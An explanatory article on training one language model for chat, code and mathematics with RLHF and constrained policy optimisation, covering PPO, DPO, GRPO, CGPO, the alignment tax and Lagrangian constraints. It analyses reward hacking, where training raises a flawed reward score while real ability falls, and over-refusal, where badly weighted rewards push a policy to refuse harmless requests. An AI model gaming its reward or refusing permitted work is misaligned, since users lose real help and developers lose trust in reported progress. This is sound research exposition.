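# Constrained policy optimisation for training one language model on chat, code and mathematics

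## How is one language model trained on several tasks by reinforcement learning?

Constrained policy optimisation is a way of tuning a large language model by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a procedure scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Constrained policy optimisation adds requirements, such as code passing its tests, that limit which responses a high score can reinforce. These limits are useful because developers usually release one model and expect it to hold a conversation, follow instructions, refuse harmful requests, write working programs and solve mathematics problems, and training for one of these skills can damage another.

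Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) proposed Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO) in *The Perfect Blend* and tried it at Meta on a model with 70 billion parameters. CGPO is the best worked-out example of constrained policy optimisation for training one language model on several tasks. It modifies an already standard training pipeline, which is described first.

### From raw text to a reward model

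The model is first pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge collection of text, and it picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and a lot of low-quality material. Pre-training alone does not teach the model which of the behaviours it has learned to use. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a coding assistant, which should recognise common programming mistakes but write code like the rare good programmers in its data rather than the average ones.

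The first step is supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to sample prompts, and the model trains on them by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used about 40 contractors to supply the labels and about 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues used mostly public collections of chat, mathematics and code for this step.

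Writing model answers is slow work, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers they like better. So in the next step labellers compare responses to the same prompt (OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine at a time), and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers commonly build it from the fine-tuned language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability that a person prefers response *a* to response *b* for prompt *x*:

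$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

If *a* scores 2 and *b* scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeller picks *a*. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices labellers made. Because only the difference enters the formula, adding ten points to both scores does not change the probability, and a score of 4 on one prompt need not mean the same quality as a score of 4 on another.

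The resulting score is useful but rough. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the preferences of labellers left out of training with about 70% accuracy.

### Reinforcement learning with a limit on drift

Now the reinforcement learning begins. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because they treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The whole procedure, from preference labels to the tuned policy, goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its usual objective has two terms:

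$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses *y* that the policy π generates. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model, and the coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. In practice, the trainer often subtracts a penalty from each response's reward, proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so its scores become unreliable if the policy moves too far. The penalty also keeps the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

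Training on several tasks uses the same loop as training on one, with prompts drawn from all the tasks. A batch might contain a request for travel advice, an algebra problem, a programming exercise and a question about making a bomb. The policy answers each prompt, a reward model scores the answers, and the combined update changes the weights that all the tasks share. Before CGPO, developers usually scored the answers to every prompt with the same weighted sum of several reward models.

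### PPO, DPO and GRPO

Algorithms differ in how they turn scores into updates, but most use the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than some baseline. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm most used in early RLHF, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO trains an additional network, the value function, whose prediction of the reward serves as the baseline. It also clips each update. With their preferred setting of 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.10 before the update earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.12. On seven robotics tasks, the clipped version averaged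 0.82 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, while the version without clipping or any other penalty averaged −0.39. The clip restrains only a single update, so many small updates can still take the policy far from the starting model. The KL penalty restrains that total distance.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective above and showed that its best possible policy fixes the reward: up to a constant for each prompt, the reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of its probability under that policy divided by its probability under the starting model. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, since only differences count there. One can therefore train the language model directly on preference pairs, where *w* marks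 the preferred response and *l* the other:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which the Bradley-Terry model also uses. DPO is stable and takes little compute, but in its basic form it trains on a fixed set of pairs and not on new responses from the policy as it changes.

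Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) goes the other way and samples heavily. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to get rid of PPO's value function, typically a network about as large as the policy itself. GRPO draws a group of *G* responses to the same prompt (64 in the original experiments) and uses their average reward as the baseline:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here *rᵢ* is the reward of response *i*, μ is the group's average reward, and *s* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how widely they spread around that average.

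Suppose four answers to a problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The update keeps PPO's clipping.

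The original version of GRPO scored responses with a learned reward model and kept a KL penalty, the limit on drift that early RLHF treated as essential. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version that keeps the penalty but gives a reward of 1 to an answer that matches the reference and 0 to any other, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In work on mathematics, *AgentMath* (2025) drops the penalty to let the policy explore more freely, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also leaves it out.

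### Why a preference score is weak evidence on code and mathematics

In conversation, a reader's impression of an answer is close to what developers want to improve. In mathematics, a reader can easily mistake a wrong answer for a right one, because a derivation with one sign error reads almost exactly like a correct one. A program with one wrong comparison may look tidier than a working one, and the error shows only when the program runs.

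Xu and colleagues give an example from their reward model, a 70-billion-parameter network whose training data included mathematics and code comparisons. The prompt is to simplify 9 × (12/7) × (−35/36). Two responses cancel the common factors in much the same way and explain each step, but one drops the minus sign early on and arrives at 15, while the other arrives at the correct answer, −15. The wrong response scored higher, at 4.75 compared with 4.59.

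Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of 0.16 is close to a tie, with a 54% chance that a labeller would prefer the wrong answer. But if these two responses formed a GRPO group by themselves, the mean reward would be 4.67 and the standard deviation 0.08, so the wrong answer would receive an advantage of +1 and the correct answer −1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives this small gap the same advantages as a large one, and here they push the model in the wrong direction. A program that compared each result with −15 would give the wrong answer a reward of 0 and the correct answer a reward of 1, which would reverse the signs of the advantages. The KL penalty offers little protection, since slightly wrong derivations are the sort of text that the starting model already produces.

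Xu and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur. But a policy that samples many responses per prompt over hundreds of updates will come across the reward model's errors, and the updates favour responses that the reward model scores too highly. The measured reward then rises while the policy does the intended task no better, or does it worse. This is called reward hacking, though it need not involve any intent to deceive.

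A related term, capability regression, means a fall in some skill during training meant to improve the model. It can happen without a reward model. In one experiment in *DeepSeekMath*, researchers trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters first on code and then on mathematics, by ordinary next-token prediction. Its score on the coding test HumanEval fell from 25.0% after the code stage to 12.2% after the mathematics stage, and its score on a second coding test, MBPP, fell from 40.0% to 17.0%. When the researchers mixed the code and mathematics into a single stage, the model scored 29.3% on HumanEval and 39.4% on MBPP. A drop in coding ability after reinforcement learning is therefore not by itself proof of reward hacking, in which the model exploits a flawed score. The model may merely have forgotten something that the new training did not exercise.

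### The four benchmarks

Two coding tests and two mathematics tests carry most of the evidence about CGPO.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each prompt gives the first line of a function and a short description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. Unit tests, on average 7.7 per problem, then run the code on inputs with known outputs. The usual score is the share of problems the model solves in a single attempt, which was 28.8% for OpenAI's Codex in 2021. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 tasks for entry-level programmers. Each task has a brief description and three tests, which are included in the prompt.

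MATH contains mathematics competition problems in subjects from prealgebra to precalculus, and Xu and colleagues used 5,000 of them. GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that need several steps of reasoning but only elementary arithmetic. Scoring on both depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference, regardless of the quality of the working.

Before a script can mark a response, it has to find the answer in it. In the training by Xu and colleagues, mathematics prompts ask the model to finish with a set phrase, and the checker looks for the answer in the last sentence. For code, the checker runs the contents of the code block against the tests. A correct solution in the wrong format fails, and Xu and colleagues accept these false failures on the grounds that they teach the model to follow the requested format. A pass rate obtained this way therefore reflects both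 the ability to solve the problem and the habit of putting the solution where the script looks for it.

The mixture depends on the prompt. In zero-shot testing the prompt contains only the task. In few-shot testing it also contains several solved examples (Austin and colleagues set aside ten MBPP problems for this), which show the model both how to reach an answer and what a finished one looks like. Scores can differ greatly between the two. Before any reinforcement learning, the supervised model used by Xu and colleagues solved 62% of HumanEval with four examples in the prompt and 9% with none, so its low zero-shot score doesn't mean that it could hardly program. Xu and colleagues still regard the zero-shot prompt as closer to real use, where people rarely supply worked examples. Their preference is reasonable, because code is of little use to someone who cannot extract and run it.

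All four benchmarks date from 2021 and are easy for current models. Even in the 2024 experiment, the starting model already scored 86% on GSM8K, close to the ceiling. The benchmarks are nearly useless for ranking today's models, but the main experiment used them, and they can still reveal a loss. If a model could write a short Python function before training but cannot afterwards, it has lost either the skill or the habit of presenting its answer in a usable form. The case for constrained methods depends on whether one model can get better at chat without getting worse at code and mathematics.

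## Does RLHF with PPO make models worse at code and maths?

Reinforcement learning with a reward model can lower a language model's scores on tasks outside the training prompts. In 2022, OpenAI found that PPO lowered scores on reading comprehension and translation. There is less evidence on code and mathematics. DeepSeek saw programming performance fall as a learned reward rose, but it used GRPO, not PPO. In experiments where the reward depends only on success at the task, reinforcement learning does little harm to a model's other skills.

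### Three causes of a falling score

If a model passes fewer HumanEval problems after training, it may have lost the skill, so that it can't write the function however it is prompted. It may have changed its output format, so that the scoring script can't extract a correct function. Or the training may have optimised a flawed reward that scored bad programs higher than good ones.

Researchers can check for a change of format by adding worked examples to the prompt, or by extracting the code from failed responses by hand. If the score recovers, the model still had the skill. To check for a flawed reward, they can score the same programs with the reward model and with unit tests as training proceeds. If the reward rises while the pass rate falls, the reward model is scoring code incorrectly. When neither check finds a problem, the most likely explanation is that the model lost the skill, particularly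 if the training prompts contained no programming, because then the reward model never scored a program. The causes can also combine. For example, a reward model that gives long explanations higher scores may train the model to use a format that the evaluation script can't parse.

### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* called such losses an alignment tax, meaning ability that a model loses when developers train it to follow users' wishes better. The paper reports standard language tests of GPT-3 models trained with PPO on about 31,000 customer prompts. These are the scores of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included worked examples. PPO-ptx is a modified version of the training, explained below.

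| Test | How the model answers | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension | writes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC, questions about a text | writes | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| DROP, reading with simple reasoning | writes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | writes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, plausible continuations | chooses | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
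| RTE, whether a conclusion follows | chooses | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| SST, positive or negative sentiment | chooses | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |

The scores in the first three rows measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. The translation row uses a similar measure called BLEU, and the last three rows give the percentage of correct choices.

PPO left the model 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 13 points below it on translation. The supervised column is a less reliable baseline than it looks, because PPO started from a different supervised model, which had trained on the human demonstrations for two passes instead of sixteen, with some pre-training text mixed in. At the smallest size, 1.3 billion parameters, this starting model scored higher than GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and DROP.

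OpenAI's remedy, PPO-ptx, adds a third term to the usual objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

The first bracket contains the reward and the KL penalty. In the new term, *z* is a passage from the pre-training data, and the objective increases when the policy gives that passage a higher probability. In effect, the model continues its original next-token training while it learns from the reward model. OpenAI set the weight γ to 27.8 and used eight pre-training examples for every reinforcement learning episode, which doubled the training time.

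PPO-ptx recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation, and labellers liked its answers about as much as those of plain PPO. But when trained for twice as long, the 1.3-billion-parameter model again scored slightly below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and DROP.

A stronger KL penalty would take less compute, but raising its coefficient β to 100 times the normal value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model left the losses in place and sharply reduced the reward. One plausible reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to customer prompts, while pre-training text covers a far wider range of language.

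Answer format may explain part of the drop in scores, because every large drop in the table came on a test where the model had to write its answer. The evaluation cut each answer off at the first line break and compared it with a short reference, so a model that had learned to reply in full, polite sentences would lose points even when it could answer correctly. The multiple-choice tests required no written answer. The script compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options, and PPO did about as well as GPT-3 or better, except on HellaSwag, where it scored three points lower.

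That suggests format matters, but a few things count against it being the full explanation. The prompts already contained examples of the short answers OpenAI wanted, translating a sentence is harder than choosing an ending, and the pattern is less consistent in the smaller models, where sentiment scores also fell. We could learn more from reading a sample of the failed answers than from the scores.

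A flawed reward is a poor explanation of these losses, which appeared outside the task the reward model was meant to score. On that task, answering customer prompts, labellers preferred the PPO model's answers to the supervised model's, so the reward model worked reasonably well there.

None of these tests measures programming or mathematics. DROP comes closest to mathematics, with questions such as which age group is second largest in a paragraph of census percentages. For code, OpenAI showed a few examples of the model explaining programs but did not measure how often it succeeded. The InstructGPT results therefore show that PPO training with a learned reward can lower scores on tasks the model is not being trained on, but not whether this happens for code and mathematics.

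### The same tax without PPO

Lin, Lin and colleagues (*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, 2023) studied the losses in OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it first on shared chatbot conversations and then on preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They used the exact model from which preference training began as their baseline, unlike the published InstructGPT table.

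Their main method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, was simpler than PPO. In each round, the policy wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best response to each prompt, and the policy trained on the selected responses by ordinary next-token prediction. The method has no value function and does not explicitly penalise bad responses.

The tax appeared even without PPO. As the reward rose over ten rounds, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse, while scores on common-sense questions improved at first and then fell. Lin and colleagues also found trade-offs between reward and retained ability when they tested PPO and DPO. The tax therefore does not require PPO. Training hard towards a preference score seems to be enough to cause it, at least in a small model.

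The paper then compared ways to reduce the loss of ability, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and training only a small set of added weights. All of these helped but gave up some reward. Averaging the model's weights from before and after preference training was the simplest method and gave the best compromise. A refined version, which uses different proportions for different layers, also worked on Zephyr-7B-β, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. It modestly raised the model's reading score from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and even its win rate in a chat comparison judged by GPT-4, from 8.1% to 9.3%.

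Two of the comparisons cover OpenAI's remedies. Mixing in pre-training text did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common-sense questions and translation, even with four times as much pre-training text as preference data. A stronger KL penalty somewhat reduced the drop in performance from PPO, but averaging gave a better trade-off.

Like OpenAI, Lin and colleagues did not test code or mathematics. Their design also cannot distinguish a loss of skill from a change in answer format. Averaging the weights moves the model back towards both its old knowledge and its old way of answering, so a recovered score could reflect either.

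Their notes on getting PPO to work do describe a failure of the algorithm itself. Some runs collapsed. The model suddenly refused to answer or wrote incomplete sentences, its responses became shorter, and the reward dropped. The error in PPO's value function rose sharply before or during the collapse. When the researchers went back three iterations and restarted the value function, training improved for a while but often collapsed again after another 10 to 20 iterations.

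A model in that state would also fail a coding test, but reward hacking would not be the cause, because the measured reward fell. Reports that PPO ruined a model's coding should therefore show the reward curve next to the benchmark score.

### A learned reward rises and coding falls

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a more direct measurement. DeepSeek trained a reward model to score how helpful an answer was, using 66,000 pairs of responses to questions that did not call for extended reasoning. An earlier DeepSeek model compared each pair four times, with the order shuffled, and the researchers kept only the pairs with a clear winner. They also balanced the lengths of winning and losing responses overall.

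When DeepSeek's researchers trained a policy with this reward model, the reward rose while performance fell on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. DeepSeek checks solutions to these problems with test cases. The researchers classify the result as reward hacking.

DeepSeek's account consists of a short paragraph and a chart, so it is better evidence that the two measures diverged than of why they did. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on general questions. In its final training, it used learned rewards for general prompts and rule-based rewards for code. If the run in the chart used the same split, the reward model never scored a contest program. The policy could then have become more helpful in conversation while getting worse at programming, without any error in the reward.

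DeepSeek-R1 writes out a long chain of working before its final answer, but the helpfulness model scored only the final summary. Training could also have made the working less useful on hard problems, because there was no reward for keeping it useful. This is speculation, and a human comparison of chat answers from early and late in the run would help to test it. If people liked the late answers no better, the reward was misleading, but if they clearly preferred them, lost skill would become the more likely cause.

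DeepSeek treated the problem as serious enough to use the preference reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of reinforcement learning.

A second DeepSeek experiment shows that coding can get worse even without a learned reward. DeepSeek's models sometimes mixed languages in their reasoning, so the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this kept the language consistent and left the mathematics score about the same, but slightly lowered the coding score. Because the reward comes from a simple word count and worked as intended, the small loss looks more like a trade-off for readability than a result of the model exploiting an error in the reward.

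Both experiments come from a project that used GRPO, so we cannot infer from them what PPO would have done. Reinforcement learning does not inherently make models worse at mathematics. Using GRPO with rewards for correct answers and the requested format, DeepSeek raised a model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Reinforcement learning that forgets less

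If preference training erodes a model's existing skills, other kinds of further training might too. Two studies from 2025 found that reinforcement learning erodes them less than supervised fine-tuning does.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained some copies with supervised fine-tuning and others with GRPO, using a binary success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare the two methods at the same level of success on the new task. They then tested the models' earlier skills on six benchmarks, including HumanEval.

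Training with GRPO left the old skills almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning damaged them, most of all when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss in the old skills. The main comparison combines the benchmarks, so it does not isolate coding, but it would have shown a large fall across all of them.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition test network, regardless of the training method, and 71% in the language models.

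A made-up example shows why reinforcement learning might move a model less than fine-tuning on demonstrations. Suppose a model solves a type of problem correctly in two styles, using style A 90% of the time and style B 10%, and fine-tuning it on demonstrations written mostly in style B swaps those proportions. The KL divergence from the original model is then 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76, though the model solves no more problems than before. A reward for correctness gives both styles a 1, so it doesn't push the model towards either.

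Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea by giving supervised learning the same advantage. In the image network, they calculated which correct labels required the smallest movement from the original model, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also fine-tuned a model on answers written by a model trained with reinforcement learning, and it retained as much as that model did. How far the training answers move the model from its starting point therefore seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

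*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and credits on-policy data, meaning responses that the current policy writes during training. REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, could resist forgetting as well as GRPO, so GRPO's way of computing advantages probably doesn't explain the resistance. Fine-tuning only on responses from the initial model caused severe forgetting, but having the model write new responses at the start of each pass through the data was enough to reduce it.

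The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) relates the difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the two directions of KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning averages over the answers in the training data, so the model must give probability to whatever those answers contain. Reinforcement learning averages over the policy's own answers, so the policy can settle on good answers it already tends to give.

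### Is PPO at fault, or its reward?

The results on forgetting do not show that RLHF is harmless, because *RL's Razor* based its reward on whether an answer succeeded, not on a preference score. A reward model seldom gives two answers exactly the same score. In the example above, suppose it scores style B 0.1 higher than style A. Under the standard RLHF objective, the best policy multiplies the odds of B by e raised to the power 0.1/β. With OpenAI's β of 0.02, that is a factor of 148, and the share of answers in style B rises from 10% to 94%. The policy still samples its own answers, as on-policy training requires, but the objective now favours a large change in the policy for a score difference that may mean nothing.

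This would explain why the alignment tax appears with learned rewards across different algorithms. OpenAI found it with PPO, Lin and colleagues also found it with rejection sampling and DPO, and DeepSeek saw coding performance fall in a project that used GRPO. When Shenfeld and colleagues used GRPO but rewarded only success, most of the loss disappeared. On this evidence, the learned reward causes more of the loss than PPO does, although PPO's value function is also a weakness.

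The question remains open because the experiments differ in more than the reward. OpenAI and Lin and colleagues trained mainly on conversation and general instructions, while Shenfeld and colleagues trained on problems with definite answers. Training on mathematics may help preserve programming skill in a way that training on conversation does not. The role of KL divergence is also unsettled. If forgetting depends largely on how far the model moves from its starting point on the training prompts, OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the KL penalty should have protected the old skills, but it did not.

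A cleaner experiment would train the same starting model twice with PPO on the same mixture of chat, code and mathematics, using a learned reward for code in one run and unit tests in the other. It would report the reward during training and score the trained models' programs with and without worked examples in the prompt. The PPO baseline in the CGPO paper is closer to this than the studies above, since it is trained with a learned reward on code and mathematics and then tested on both.

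## How does a constraint differ from a weighted reward?

When developers care about several qualities, they usually score each one, multiply the scores by fixed weights and add the results. A high score on one quality can then make up for a low score on another. A constraint instead sets a limit on one quality, and the policy has to stay within it however well it does on the rest.

### Why one set of weights fails

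Suppose one model scores responses for helpfulness and another for safety, and the policy's reward is the helpfulness score plus *w* times the safety score. In the invented scores below, the two prompts ask how to stop a frozen program and how to make a poison. The safety model scores refusals slightly higher than harmless answers because its training data contained no dangerous refusals.

| Prompt | Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Total, *w* = 1 | Total, *w* = 2.5 | Total, *w* = 3 |
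|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen program | answers | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Frozen program | refuses | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Poison | answers | 8 | −1 | 7 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Poison | refuses | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

No single weight works for both prompts, because the harmless prompt needs a weight below 2 and the dangerous prompt needs one above 2.67. With a weight of 1, the policy is rewarded for helping with the frozen program but also for giving the recipe for poison. With a weight of 3, refusal earns more reward on both prompts. With a weight of 2.5, the policy would refuse to help with the frozen program and explain how to make the poison.

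Real scores can fail in the same way. The gap between two Bradley-Terry scores reflects how reliably labellers prefer one response to the other, not how much harm the worse one would do. A clear, complete recipe can therefore score far higher on helpfulness than a refusal.

Discarding every response with a safety score below zero, then choosing the most helpful of the rest, gives the right result for both prompts. This rule discards the recipe, so its 8 points for helpfulness no longer count.

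*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) makes a similar comparison on an artificial problem with two rewards, where the aim was to trace the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which one reward can improve only if the other gets worse. Methods that merged the preferences into a single reward could not trace it, but maximising one reward while keeping the other above a minimum came close.

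### A limit on an average

The standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions and rewards. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

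Here *J_R* is the policy's average reward, *J_{C_k}* is its average cost of type *k*, and *d_k* is the limit on that cost. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) gives a response a cost of 1 if it breaks a requirement and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then a failure rate, so a limit of 0.01 allows 1% of responses to fail.

Limiting an average is weaker than discarding individual responses, and its effect depends heavily on which quantity is averaged. Suppose a developer applied the limit to the raw safety scores in the table and required a mean of at least 0.5. Answering both prompts gives a mean of 0. Reaching 0.5 by refusing the harmless prompt gives up 2 points of helpfulness, while reaching it by refusing the poison prompt just often enough gives up 2.67. The most helpful policy that meets this constraint would therefore refuse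 the harmless prompt and continue to explain the poison.

Pass/fail costs remove the problem. Both responses to the harmless prompt have a cost of 0, so refusing it doesn't lower the cost, and only the recipe has a cost of 1. Even a fixed weight would then work if it were above 8. So part of the benefit of constrained methods comes from using pass/fail costs instead of graded scores.

### The Lagrangian method

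Gradient-based training needs a single quantity to increase. The Lagrangian method supplies one by attaching an adjustable weight, called a multiplier, to each constraint:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k\,\big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big)$$

If a policy exceeds a limit, the bracket is positive, and increasing λ lowers the whole expression without bound. If a policy is within every limit, setting each λ to zero gives the lowest value, which is the reward alone. The best policy in this min-max problem is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that stay within every limit.

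In practice, the trainer alternates between two steps. It updates the policy using reward minus λ times cost as the score of each response. Then it measures the average cost on a batch and adjusts the multiplier with step size η:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

In this example, the limit on harmful responses is 5%, the multiplier starts at 1 and the step size is 10. On a typical dangerous prompt, the harmful answer has a helpfulness reward of 4 and the refusal has 1.5, and only the harmful answer has a cost.

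| Round | Multiplier | Score of harmful answer | Score of refusal | Harmful share measured | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 25% | 1.0 + 10 × 0.20 = 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 10% | 3.0 + 10 × 0.05 = 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2% | 3.5 − 10 × 0.03 = 3.2 |

In the first round, training still favours the harmful answer. The failure rate is well over the limit, so the multiplier jumps to 3 and training then favours the refusal. By the third round the failure rate is within the limit, and the multiplier starts to fall. If the failure rate stayed there without a penalty, the multiplier would reach zero and training would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

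At any moment, the policy is still training on a weighted reward. But the developer chooses a tolerable failure rate, and the algorithm adjusts the weight as the policy changes. A failure rate is much easier to choose sensibly than the relative weight of two reward models.

### Why multipliers are delicate in large models

The multiplier depends on past violations as well as the current one, so it tends to overshoot. In the example, harmful answers score lower than refusals whenever the multiplier is above 2.5. At the end of round 3 it is 3.2, and even with no harmful answers it would take two more rounds to drop below 2.5. Meanwhile, the policy becomes more cautious than the limit requires. Once the multiplier falls below 2.5, harmful answers score higher than refusals again, and the cycle can start over.

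A smaller step size reduces the overshoot but leaves the policy violating the constraint for longer. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* that continuous adjustment needs carefully tuned learning rates and a long run, both impractical when training large language models.

The trainer also has to estimate the failure rate from a limited number of responses. Suppose the limit is 1%, the true rate is 2% and each batch contains 64 responses. About 27% of batches will contain no failures, and each of those will lower the multiplier even though the policy is failing at twice the permitted rate. Averaging over several batches reduces the noise but makes the multiplier slower to adjust to a real change in the failure rate.

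Some constraints set limits that no policy can meet. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a constrained problem and its min-max form are equivalent if some policy meets every limit with a margin. Without such a policy, the multiplier for an infeasible constraint can keep rising until the constraint far outweighs the reward. Girgis and colleagues warn that one infeasible constraint can stall progress on the others, and they have no general method for choosing limits.

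### Two early uses in language models

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) placed limits on the rewards themselves in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They used composite rewards, in which each component model scores one aspect of a text. Past a certain point, a higher score on such a model goes with worse human ratings, an effect called overoptimisation. A fixed weight continues to push the score up beyond that point.

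Moskovitz and colleagues try to keep each component of the reward within the range where it is still a good guide to quality. Suppose human ratings improve as a fluency score rises to 0.7 and then get worse. A weighted sum still gives 0.9 a higher reward than 0.7, but with a constraint at 0.7, the multiplier can cancel the incentive to go higher. The turning points are unknown, so the researchers search for them during a single training run with a gradient-free method. The search needs an outside measure of quality because the component scores alone don't show where they stop being reliable. According to the paper, this approach improved performance on the evaluation measure.

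In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) set a limit on harm. Crowdworkers compared responses for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. They also labelled each response as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The researchers then trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons.

A limit on cost needs a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry comparisons don't provide. Dai and colleagues solved this by adding a term to the cost model's training loss, −log σ(*sC*), where *C* is the cost and *s* is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The term pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it.

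Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so training with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier limits the average cost instead, with an adjustable safety margin. However, the average can meet the limit even when some responses are very harmful. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. A larger margin makes such cases less likely but does not rule them out.

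Later methods tried to close the gap. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two of them. HC-RLHF replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty.

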